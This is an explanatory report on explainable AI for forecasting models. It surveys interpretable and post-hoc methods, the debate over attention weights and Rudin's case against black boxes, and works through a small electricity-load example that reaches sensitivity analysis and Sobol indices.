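# Explainable artificial intelligence: how black-box forecasting models are explained, and what the explanations are worth

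## What explainable AI is for, and a forecast to explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that aims to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. It overlaps with the older field of interpretable machine learning, and authors often use the two names interchangeably. Some XAI methods produce models simple enough for people to understand directly, while others produce a separate explanation of how an existing, opaque model behaves. Forecasting is a natural use for both. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) describes machine-learning forecasters that can outperform classical economic models but that analysts find hard to audit or to use for policy.

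### Forecasting models as black boxes

A forecasting model is a function, usually written f, that takes a list of numbers, called inputs or features, and returns a prediction. A model of electricity demand might predict tomorrow's highest demand from today's demand, the temperature and the type of day. In training, an algorithm searches a family of functions for one whose predictions on past cases come close to what happened. The choice of family largely determines how much of the trained model a person can understand.

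Linear regression, the standard tool of older forecasting, limits the search to functions that multiply each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and add up the results. Each coefficient gives the effect of a one-unit rise in its input while the other inputs stay the same. But unless the modeller adds special terms by hand, the effect of heat on demand must be a straight line and must be the same on a Sunday as on a Monday.

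Boosted trees drop that restriction. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in a number, and boosting adds up many such trees, each trained to correct the errors that the earlier ones left. Anyone can follow one small tree, but with several hundred, the forecast is a sum of several hundred numbers, and the same input may appear in any of the trees, under conditions that depend on other inputs. Molnar notes in *Methods Overview* that if each tree contains only one question, the sum reduces to something like a set of separate curves, one for each input, which a person can plot and read. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from combining several questions in the same tree.

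A neural network passes its inputs through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the result. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and as Molnar says, no human can follow the exact route from input to output. This is true even for the network's owner, who can see every weight. A model is a black box in this sense if people can observe its outputs but cannot follow how it produces them.

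### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Many models need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting mail by postal code. In such cases, either mistakes do little harm or people have studied the problem thoroughly enough to trust the system without an explanation. They argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, which means that the quantity training optimises leaves out something that matters about the task. They distinguish this from uncertainty. A forecaster can express uncertainty about tomorrow's demand as an error range, but that range doesn't account for a goal that nobody specified.

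Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people ask for interpretability when accuracy on test data fails to capture the consequences of using a model in practice. He also questions the common claim that explanations create trust. If trust means confidence that the model predicts well, a good test record already provides it, and no explanation is needed. An explanation therefore has to serve some purpose that accuracy figures cannot, and that purpose depends on who is asking.

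Developers use explanations to look for errors. A model can score well by relying on a pattern in the training data that will not hold later. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call this by its usual name, Clever Hans, after the horse that seemed to do sums but was reading cues from its questioner. Molnar suggests explaining the worst forecasts to see whether the case was hard, the record was mislabelled or the model was at fault.

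People who must act on a prediction need to know the reasons for that particular prediction. In an example from *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), software recommends an activity for an intelligence analyst to investigate, and the analyst has to know why before pursuing it. An engineer using a demand forecast to decide whether to start a reserve power station is in the same position. Such users also want to know when the system fails. Lipton observes that the pattern of mistakes can matter as much as their number, since it is worth keeping a person in charge if a model fails on cases that people find easy.

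People affected by a decision, such as rejected loan applicants, want grounds to contest it, and some laws give them a claim to an explanation. Lipton holds that the explanation must state reasons that could turn out to be false, and that there must be a way to change the decision if they do. He found little research at the time that addressed these requirements.

Scientists also use models to generate hypotheses. A regression might show a strong association between a drug and birth defects, which researchers can then test by other means.

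These purposes can conflict. A scientist may spend days studying a model's general behaviour, while an engineer has only minutes to understand one forecast. A developer wants an explanation to reveal the model's worst faults, but a company answering a complaint may prefer one that satisfies the customer. Lipton warns that people who tune explanations to please their audience may produce plausible but misleading ones, even unintentionally. He compares these to explanations that credit college admissions decisions to an applicant's "leadership" but disguise discrimination.

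### From MYCIN to DARPA

People wanted explanations of computer output before today's black-box models existed. MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program, advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. It used if-then rules acquired from medical experts, each with a number for the strength of its conclusion. Whenever the program prompted a physician for information, the physician could type WHY to see the reason for the question.

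*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces such a session. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program responds by printing its rule 37. The organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen are already known, and under the rule, if the infection also did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up rule 3, which uses the family to identify the organism. The command HOW works in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to its source. When the physician uses it to ask about the organism's use of oxygen, the program prints the rule that settled the point. For the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

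During the consultation, the program stored a tree of goals and subgoals, with a record of which rules had succeeded and why others had failed. It moved up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW. The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 standard components, each with a template, so the program could translate any rule into English. It displayed the same rule it had run, so the explanation could hardly differ from the reasoning.

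Even so, the explanations often fell short. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, traces the facility to a debugging command that displayed the current rule in programming code. It also reports a later survey of 200 physicians, in which good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. According to the chapter, MYCIN could cite a rule but lacked the medical knowledge that made the rule true. Experienced doctors could supply that knowledge themselves, but students could not, so an accurate citation explained little to them.

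According to Gunning and Aha, the older rule-based systems were too brittle for the complexity of the real world, and the machine learning models that replaced them performed well but were opaque. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, responded with a programme that did much to popularise the abbreviation XAI. The agency formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the briefing for potential applicants, already listed the psychology of explanation alongside the technical work.

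Eleven teams built explainable models and the interfaces to present them, and another studied what makes an explanation satisfactory to people. DARPA had three broad strategies in mind: altering neural networks so that their internal features make more sense to people, training models with a more readable structure from the start, and experimenting on a black box from outside to infer an approximate model of it. Gunning and Aha illustrate the motive with a graph on which the most accurate techniques are the least explainable. They call the graph notional, meaning that it illustrates an assumed trade-off and is not plotted from measurements.

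### The main distinctions

DARPA's strategies fall on both sides of the field's most important division, between intrinsic interpretability and post-hoc explanation. A model is intrinsically interpretable if it is simple or structured enough for a person to understand by reading it, such as a linear formula with few inputs or a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. This lets the modeller keep the most accurate model available, but the explanation can then be wrong as well as the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and Mumuni and Mumuni caution that post-hoc methods may compromise it.

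Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation addresses a single forecast, for example why tomorrow's figure is so high. A global explanation addresses the model's behaviour over all its data, for example how its forecasts respond to heat in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim link the choice to the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants a particular decision justified needs a local explanation, and someone looking for bias or scientific understanding may need a global one. Inferring one from the other is risky, because an input that dominates one forecast may be irrelevant to the next.

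Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. According to Molnar, such methods take cases from the data, change them, run the model on the changed cases and summarise the results. Model-specific methods use the model's internals, such as the weights of a neural network. They can exploit more detail, but an analyst who switches to another type of model has to switch methods too.

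None of these distinctions is sharp. In a linear regression, multiplying each coefficient by its input's difference from the average produces attributions, which are numbers that give each input's share in the forecast. The Shapley value, a well-known post-hoc method, would produce exactly the same numbers for the same model.

The field's terminology is less settled than its methods. Lipton's reading of the literature suggested that "interpretability" is ill-defined, rather than a term everyone understands but nobody has managed to write down. Even "transparency" had at least three meanings in the papers he examined: that a person can work through the whole model, that each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not transparent in the first sense, and a compact neural network may come closer. Doshi-Velez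 and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, but acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive.

This confusion over terms has persisted. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by specialists, notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, and that review articles fail to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a readable model. In 2025, Mumuni and Mumuni still found no consensus, and they use the two words interchangeably. Calling a model interpretable therefore conveys little unless the author specifies in what sense and to whom.

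### The model, the data and the world

A more damaging confusion is over whether an explanation describes what the model does with its inputs, what pattern the data contain, or what causes what in the world. These may differ, as they do in a medical case that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The data contained the same pattern, since asthma patients in the records did die less often. But they did so because they had received more aggressive treatment, not because asthma protects against pneumonia. A hospital that used the model to decide who gets urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive.

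A perfectly faithful explanation of that model would have shown that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but a reader who concluded that asthma lowers the actual risk would have been badly misled. García-García and colleagues give a similar example from economics. A model may use the number of police in a district to predict crime, because cities send more officers where crime is high, but concluding that fewer police would mean less crime would be a serious mistake.

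An explanation describes only the model it was made for. Several models may predict about equally well yet yield different interpretations, which researchers call the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible versions of one event. Molnar notes that reading an explanation as a finding about the data requires an argument that the model's structure matches the process that generated the data. Interpretations also depend on which inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

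### The load example

A small electricity forecast makes it possible to compare methods of explanation on equal terms. The model predicts tomorrow's peak load, the highest demand for power during the day, in megawatts (MW):

f = 500 + 0.5·L + T²·W

Here L is today's peak load in MW, T is the temperature in degrees above 20 °C, and W is 1 on a working day and 0 otherwise. The forecast to explain is for a working day at 30 °C that follows a peak of 1200 MW, so L = 1200, T = 10 and W = 1. The forecast is 500 + 600 + 100 = 1200 MW.

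Explaining why a forecast is high requires a reference input to compare against, called the baseline. Here the baseline is a day off at 20 °C after a peak of 1000 MW (L = 1000, T = 0, W = 0), and its forecast is 500 + 500 + 0 = 1000 MW. The explanation must account for the 200 MW difference between this forecast and the one being explained.

This report shows the formula only so that readers can check explanations against it. With a real black box, the analyst would enter values of L, T and W and see only the forecasts. The formula also describes only the model's behaviour. If the utility cut today's peak by 100 MW by asking a factory to pause for an hour, the forecast for tomorrow would fall by 50 MW, but tomorrow's actual demand might not change.

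Some methods need a set of cases as well as a single day. For these methods, the example uses a grid of eight cases. Each input takes either its baseline or its actual value, and all eight combinations occur equally often.

| L (MW) | T (degrees above 20 °C) | W | Forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 1000 (baseline) |
| 1000 | 10 | 0 | 1000 |
| 1000 | 0 | 1 | 1000 |
| 1000 | 10 | 1 | 1100 |
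| 1200 | 0 | 0 | 1100 |
| 1200 | 10 | 0 | 1100 |
| 1200 | 0 | 1 | 1100 |
| 1200 | 10 | 1 | 1200 (day to explain) |

The average forecast over the grid is 1075 MW. An analyst who used this average as the reference instead of the baseline day would have only 125 MW to explain. Treating the inputs as independent simplifies the example, but they rarely are in real records, because a hot day tends to follow another hot day that also had a high peak.

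Half of the 200 MW is easy to assign, because raising L from 1000 to 1200 adds 100 MW whatever the other inputs are. The other 100 MW appears only when the day is both hot and a working day. This is an interaction, an effect of one input that depends on the value of another, and the formula contains no rule for dividing it between heat and the working day.

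## Models that can be read directly

The interaction between heat and working days is a good test for readable models because the main families handle it differently. Suppose the eight days of the grid are a utility's past records, and demand followed the formula. An analyst who doesn't know the formula trains a readable model on those records.

### Coefficients, paths and rules

A linear regression fitted to the eight days comes out as

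F = 475 + 0.5·L + 5·T + 50·W

The regression's coefficients can be read as three statements: each extra megawatt in today's peak adds half a megawatt to tomorrow's, each degree adds 5 MW, and a working day adds 50 MW. The first is right, but the other two are averages over days on which the effects differ. On this grid, ten degrees of heat add nothing on a day off and 100 MW on a working day, while the regression estimates 50 MW for both. It therefore forecasts 1175 MW instead of 1200 for the hot working day, and a reader can't detect this error from the coefficients. Adding a column for T²·W makes the regression fit perfectly, but only an analyst who already suspected that interaction would add it.

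The term 0.5·L is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts a quantity from its own past. A reader can trace its effect over time: if today's peak is 200 MW above normal, the term adds 100 MW to tomorrow's forecast, 50 MW to the next day's and 25 MW to the one after. The effect is harder to trace when a model uses several past values. If a model multiplies today's peak by 0.9 and yesterday's by −0.4, an analyst can't tell from either number alone how long a disturbance will last and has to run the model forward.

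A decision tree can reproduce all eight days with five yes-or-no questions. The first is whether tomorrow is a working day and, if so, the second is whether it will be hotter than 25 °C. Each of the three resulting branches then has a question about whether today's peak, L, exceeded 1100 MW. The explanation of a forecast is the path that leads to it. For example, the forecast is 1200 MW for a working day hotter than 25 °C that follows a peak above 1100 MW. The tree can capture the interaction without having it specified in advance, because the question about temperature can appear on one branch only. But the plain effect of L takes three questions, one on each branch. On real records, with hundreds of different values of L, the tree would need many more questions to approximate a straight line in steps. Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025), in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine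 learning methods*, a Bank of England working paper, say that economic forecasters rarely use single trees, because such trees predict poorly and their output jumps.

Rule lists are close relatives of trees. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in records from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list that minimises

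(share of training cases misclassified) + λ·(number of rules)

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older tree algorithms choose one condition at a time without looking for the best combination, and Rudin writes that they might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. Finding the optimum is hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute.

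### One curve per input

A generalised additive model (GAM) keeps the sum of a linear regression but replaces each straight line with a curve:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The reader gets one plot per input. To explain a forecast, they read one value off each plot and add the values up. The model computes the forecast the same way, so the explanation is exact. Statisticians traditionally build the curves from splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns them by boosting. *InterpretML* (2019) presents the EBM as part of a software package that shares the paper's name.

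1. The program sorts each input's values into bins and starts with the average, 1075 MW, as its forecast for every day.
2. It computes the errors and fits a small tree that may ask only about L. Actual demand is on average 50 MW below the forecast on days with the low value of L and 50 MW above it on the others, so the tree outputs −50 and +50.
3. It adds only a small fraction of that output to the curve for L. With a fraction of 0.1, the curve now stands at −5 and +5.
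4. It recomputes the errors and does the same for T and then for W, whose curves each move to −2.5 and +2.5. Then it returns to L, where an average error of 45 MW remains, and adds another 4.5. The rotation continues, often for thousands of rounds, until the errors on days held back from training stop falling.
5. It adds up all the trees for each input into a table with one value per bin. These tables are the curves, and the program no longer needs the trees.

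The small steps and the strict rotation matter when inputs are correlated. If the program fitted L completely before starting on T, it would attribute everything the two have in common to L. This method makes training slower, according to *InterpretML*, but forecasting is very fast because it takes only lookups and additions.

On the load records the curves settle at ±50 MW for L and ±25 MW each for T and W. The forecasts are still wrong on every one of the eight days. For the four days with L = 1000, the result is:

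| T | W | Actual (MW) | Additive model (MW) | Remaining error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1000 | 975 | +25 |
| 10 | 0 | 1000 | 1025 | −25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1000 | 1025 | −25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1100 | 1075 | +25 |

The days with L = 1200 have the same errors. More training would not remove them. In an additive model, going from T = 0 to T = 10 changes the forecast by f(10) − f(0), which doesn't depend on W, so heat must add the same amount on working days and days off. The actual amounts are 100 and 0. Whatever curves the program fits, its forecast will be off by at least 25 MW on at least one of the four days.

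An EBM therefore has a second stage. The program holds the curves fixed and checks how much a rough model of each pair of inputs would reduce the remaining errors. It keeps the best pairs and boosts again with trees that can split on both inputs of a pair. In the load records, the pair of T and W explains all the remaining error, while pairs that include L don't help because errors of +25 and −25 cancel within each combination. The table for T and W holds +25 for days that are both hot and working or neither, and −25 for all others. The forecast for the hot working day becomes 1075 + 50 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 1200 MW.

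Pair terms can make as much difference on benchmark data. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) reports that on a small classification dataset called "banana", an EBM had an AUC of 0.800 without pair terms and 0.957 with them. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

With the pair table added, the reader can no longer interpret the curve for heat by itself. The curve rises by 50 MW between the cool and the hot day, but the pair table changes this to 0 MW on days off and 100 MW on working days. Another model could make identical forecasts with quite different plots if it left the curves for T and W flat, put the whole 100 MW into the cell for hot working days and adjusted the constant.

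### The asthma rule

The best-known success of a readable model is the pneumonia case, in which a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. In the original project in the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on the same hospital records. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of about 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the version of linear regression that predicts probabilities. But the researchers could read the asthma pattern in a third model, which was made of rules in plain words. They could not tell whether the network had learned the same pattern, or others equally dangerous that the rules had not revealed, so they chose the less accurate logistic regression.

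Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), training a GAM with pair terms on 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model again assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. This time the repair was simple, because an expert can delete a term or redraw a curve and leave the rest of the model alone. Readability did not reduce accuracy, since the model's AUC of about 0.86 was slightly above that of a random forest, a black box that averages many trees.

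Finding the error required a reader who knew that asthma is dangerous and a model that had asthma as an input. If the records had listed only inhaler prescriptions, the same error would have appeared in the inhaler term, where it would have looked less absurd. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could have had the same effect, because the model would have used correlated inputs in its place.

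### Forecasting models with readable parts

Designers of forecasting models often make only the main components readable. Buckmann and Potjagailo describe one way to do this, the block-additive model. The modeller sorts the inputs into blocks that are meaningful to an economist, such as expectations or energy prices. Each block gets its own black-box model, such as boosted trees, and the forecast is the sum of their outputs. Inputs can interact within a block but not across blocks.

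The load formula already has this form, with 0.5·L in a block for persistence and T²·W in a block for weather and calendar. Each block contributes 100 MW relative to the baseline day. The 100 MW from weather and calendar doesn't have to be divided between heat and the working day, because the model's output includes only the block's total.

In a model of UK inflation that Buckmann, Potjagailo and a colleague built in this way, the blocks are a trend, global and domestic demand, and global and domestic supply. The same indicator may appear in more than one block, so the modellers separate the blocks with monotonicity constraints, which fix the direction in which an input can move the forecast. Unemployment above its normal level can only lower predicted inflation in the demand block and can only raise it in the supply block. The model forecast unseen data about as well as a random forest and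 unconstrained boosted trees did. Without the constraints, the demand block missed plausible cycles. The model's explanation of inflation is therefore partly an assumption built into it. The size of the demand effect in a given month is estimated from the data, but the modellers chose in advance what would count as demand. Constraints can also be wrong. A constraint that heat never lowers demand would fit the load formula in summer but not at 10 °C, where T = −10. There the formula also adds 100 MW on a working day, as electric heating might, and warmer weather reduces the load.

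N-BEATS, a neural network that Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues introduced in 2019, forecasts a series from its past values alone. It consists of blocks, each of which produces a partial forecast and a reconstruction of the part of the past that it has accounted for. The network subtracts the reconstruction, passes the remainder to the next block and adds up all the partial forecasts. In the general version, the partial forecasts can take any shape. The interpretable version restricts one group of blocks to low-degree polynomials in time, which bend slowly, and another to sums of sine and cosine waves, which repeat. The reader gets a trend and a seasonal pattern that add up to the forecast. On the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, the two versions had almost the same error. However, ordinary neural-network layers still set the polynomial's coefficients, so the reader can see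 the trend but not why the network predicts it. The network also takes no temperature input, so it cannot attribute a high electricity load to heat.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, by Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), does take such inputs. At each time step, part of the network scales every input by a variable-selection weight between 0 and 1, and these weights add up to 1. A second set, the attention weights, determines how much the network draws on each past time step. Averaged over many forecasts, the attention weights showed clear seasonal cycles in electricity, traffic and retail data, but no lasting pattern in stock-market volatility.

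Neither set of weights has a sign. If the network gave L a weight of 0.5, T 0.3 and W 0.2 for the hot working day, an engineer could not tell from these weights whether heat had raised or lowered the forecast, or that heat matters only on working days.

### Whether attention explains anything

The larger dispute about attention weights began with language models, where many authors had highlighted the heavily weighted words in a text and treated this as an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested the practice on networks that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. The weights correlated only weakly with how much the output changed when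 the researchers deleted a word. Shuffling the weights often hardly changed the output, and a search usually found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). A network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so weights altered by hand for each text might not be weights that any trained network would produce. They therefore trained complete rival networks to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible. On some datasets, this was much harder than Jain and Wallace's results suggested. On others, replacing attention with equal weights barely reduced accuracy, so those datasets could not settle the question. A simpler model performed better with the original weights than with the rivals' weights, which showed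 that the original weights carried information about the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected more broadly to the assumption that a prediction has only one valid explanation.

Much of the disagreement is over what "explanation" should mean, and a forecaster can accept findings from both sides. An attention layer multiplies values computed by earlier layers by weights and adds up the results. A weight of 0.2 on a value of 500 therefore contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a value of 200. The weights show where a network draws its information from, but not how it uses that information. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a husky, for which the map of regions that count as evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Electricity demand has a daily cycle, so it is reassuring to find one in the attention weights of a model that forecasts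 demand, but the same cycle could appear in a model that used yesterday's figures badly.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin wants people to stop using black boxes for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment wherever a readable model would do. She argues that if a simple model fitted to imitate a black box matched it everywhere, nobody would need the black box, and if it doesn't, some of the explanations are wrong. She also points to practical problems with COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. It requires more than 130 items of information, so if clerks mistype one per cent of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. It also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. She reports that the three rules from Florida are about as accurate as COMPAS.

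Rudin's central claim is that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. She calls DARPA's notional graph an example of blind belief in that myth. Her counterexample is a project in which she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by one per cent at most. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again, which a readable model makes easier. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model won one of the prizes, and Rudin found no difference in performance between black boxes and readable models.

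She also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best. Finite, noisy data often fit many quite different models about equally well, so the set is large and varied and probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a conjecture ("I suspect this happens often in practice"), and it clearly depends on noise. In the load example, the additive model without the pair term is off by 25 MW every day. If actual demand also varied at random with a standard deviation of 100 MW, the typical error would be about 100 MW for the true formula and 103 MW for the additive model, and a tolerance of five per cent would admit both. With random variation of only 10 MW, the errors would be 10 and 27 MW, and the same tolerance would exclude the additive model. The argument also supports only the existence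 of a simple model. Rudin acknowledges that finding it may require hard computation and expert time, which she considers justified when the stakes are high.

### Accuracy on recent benchmarks

Her critics reply that readable models do lose accuracy on some tasks. Buckmann and Potjagailo are sympathetic to additive models but write that those without interactions often do worse than random forests or boosted trees. Recent benchmarks can settle part of the argument, at least for tabular data.

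Several studies support Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be less accurate. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model (GAM) with seven other models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) ranked six models on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) came first with a mean rank of 2.75, just ahead of LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, at 2.80. On the 24 real datasets, LightGBM led with an AUC of 0.9094 against the EBM's 0.9080. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type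 of model consistently did better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs, though this advantage shrank over the years.

Other results look less favourable to readable models. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) picked 51 datasets by hand out of 1,053 and scored sixteen models, including the EBM, with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The models they single out as strongest are all black boxes: boosted trees, neural networks (including pretrained ones on small datasets) and combinations of several models. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a spline model with pair terms on 300 datasets. It came 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification.

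These findings conflict less than they seem to. Elo ratings and ranks are based on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that loses by 0.0014 on most datasets will have a poor rating even though it is almost as accurate as the models that beat it. The rating is the better guide where a small margin is worth a lot of money, but the size of the margin matters more for bail decisions or hospital triage.

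Readable models also differ widely in accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, without a black box for reference. In regression, the EBM ranked first, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was statistically level with it on raw scores. Ordinary linear models came last, and decision trees did little better. In classification, most methods overlapped in performance. For regression, at least, the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy reappears among readable models. Those that rival black boxes have many curves and pair tables, while those a person can hold in mind are less accurate.

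Additive models may have an advantage when conditions change. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed regions from the middle of datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage was 0.25 in R², the share of variation a model explains, but two datasets account for more than 60 per cent of it, and without them the average is about 0.10. The tests also covered only gaps within the range of the data, whereas forecasters worry most about days outside it, such as one hotter than any on record.

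The evidence is thinner for forecasting. TabArena leaves out data with a time order, and Buckmann and Potjagailo call the comparison between additive models and black boxes in economic prediction an open question. They suspect that the additive models' restrictions may even help, since economic series are short, their inputs are highly correlated, and a flexible model easily learns patterns that are not there. The results for UK inflation and for N-BEATS fit that view, though in both cases the modellers were testing their own design. One of Rudin's proposals would help here by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Others could then judge whether any gain in accuracy justifies the opacity.

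### When a readable model stops being readable

The most obvious limit on reading a model directly is its size. Rudin cites an estimate from psychology that people can handle about seven things at once. An EBM with 100 inputs has 100 curves and may also include dozens of the 4,950 possible pairs. Each plot is clear, but no one can picture the sum of them all. Billa and colleagues counted coefficients and tree nodes rather than measuring comprehension, which would take experiments with people. They found that adding powers and products of the inputs to a linear regression made it more accurate but greatly increased its number of terms.

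Engineered inputs make even short models hard to read. Buckmann and Potjagailo describe a neural network for US inflation that adds up a few clearly named components, such as real activity and energy prices. Every indicator enters with four past values and three moving averages, and each component passes through a network with five hidden layers, so readers can see how the components add up but not how each one is computed. In the load example, the single coefficient on a T²·W column is accurate, but an engineer still has to work out that, on a working day, the first degree above 20 °C adds 1 MW and the tenth adds 19 MW.

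Correlated terms can make coefficients meaningless while the forecasts stay good. Suppose the utility records the temperature at two stations that always agree. The terms 5·T₁ + 0·T₂ and 20·T₁ − 15·T₂ then give identical forecasts, but a reader of the second version would conclude that heat at the second station lowers demand. Real stations agree almost perfectly, so small changes in the data can swing the coefficients from one version to the other.

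Curves can also mislead where data are scarce. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of their fitted curves had pronounced bends in ranges with no data, including one for a concrete additive. They plot the number of training cases behind each curve so that readers can see which parts are based on data.

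## Sensitivity analysis: how the forecast moves when an input moves

Sensitivity analysis examines how a model's forecast responds to changes in its inputs, which an analyst can do without understanding the model's internal workings. In the simplest version, the analyst changes one input, holds the others fixed and compares the new forecast with the old one. Methods differ in how far the input moves and in whether the analyst starts from one particular day or averages over many.

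### Slopes and single changes

A derivative is the change in the forecast per unit of change in one input, when that change is very small. For the load model, the derivative is 0.5 with respect to L and 2·T·W with respect to T. On the hot working day, these are 0.5 MW per megawatt of today's peak and 20 MW per degree. Someone without the formula could find the figure for heat by running the model at 29 °C and 31 °C. The forecasts are 1181 and 1221 MW, a difference of 40 MW over two degrees, or 20 MW per degree.

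The derivatives 20 and 0.5 have different units, so they can't be compared directly. Analysts commonly multiply each derivative by the standard deviation of its input. On the grid, the standard deviations are 5 degrees for T and 100 MW for L, which gives 100 MW for heat and 50 MW for today's peak. The working-day input has no useful derivative because it can't change by a small amount. Derivatives are even less useful for boosted trees, whose forecasts are flat between thresholds and jump at them, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, however much the input affects the forecast.

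Derivatives are also unreliable for large changes. Cooling the day by ten degrees lowers the forecast by only 100 MW, rather than the 200 MW implied by a slope of 20 MW per degree, because the slope flattens as the temperature drops. For a change of that size, the analyst has to make the change and run the model again. The analyst can start from the hot working day and reset one input to its baseline value, or start from the baseline day and give one input its actual value.

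| Input | Fall in forecast when reset to baseline (MW) | Rise in forecast when added to the baseline day (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 100 | 100 |
| T | 100 | 0 |
| W | 100 | 0 |
| Sum | 300 | 100 |

The gap between the two days is 200 MW, and neither sum matches it because of the interaction between heat and a working day, which adds 100 MW only when both are present. Removing either one removes the full 100 MW, so the left-hand column includes it twice. The right-hand column leaves it out, because adding heat or a working day alone doesn't produce the interaction.

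Each column is still correct as a list of separate experiments. An engineer who wants to know how much the forecast would fall if the hot weather ended overnight needs the 100 MW in the left column. Starting from the baseline is riskier for finding out which inputs matter, because the analyst sees only four of the eight grid days, none of them a hot working day, and may drop temperature from the model as useless.

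### Shares of the variance

Variance-based analysis looks at all the days together. It starts from the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean, and works out how much of it each input accounts for. On the grid, the mean is 1075 MW and the variance is 4375 MW². The results are known as Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Each input i has two:

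first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f)

total index: STᵢ = E[Var(f | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(f)

Here Xᵢ is the input being analysed, X₋ᵢ is all the other inputs, E is an average and the bar means "given". To find the first-order index of temperature, the analyst averages the forecasts for all the cool days (1050 MW) and for all the hot days (1100 MW). Each average is 25 MW from the mean, so the variance of the two averages is 625, or 0.143 of the total variance.

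For the total index, the analyst holds L and W fixed and lets only T vary. The variance is 0 on days off, when the forecast doesn't move, and 2500 on working days, when it moves by 100 MW. The average of the two is 1250, which is 0.286 of the total variance of 4375.

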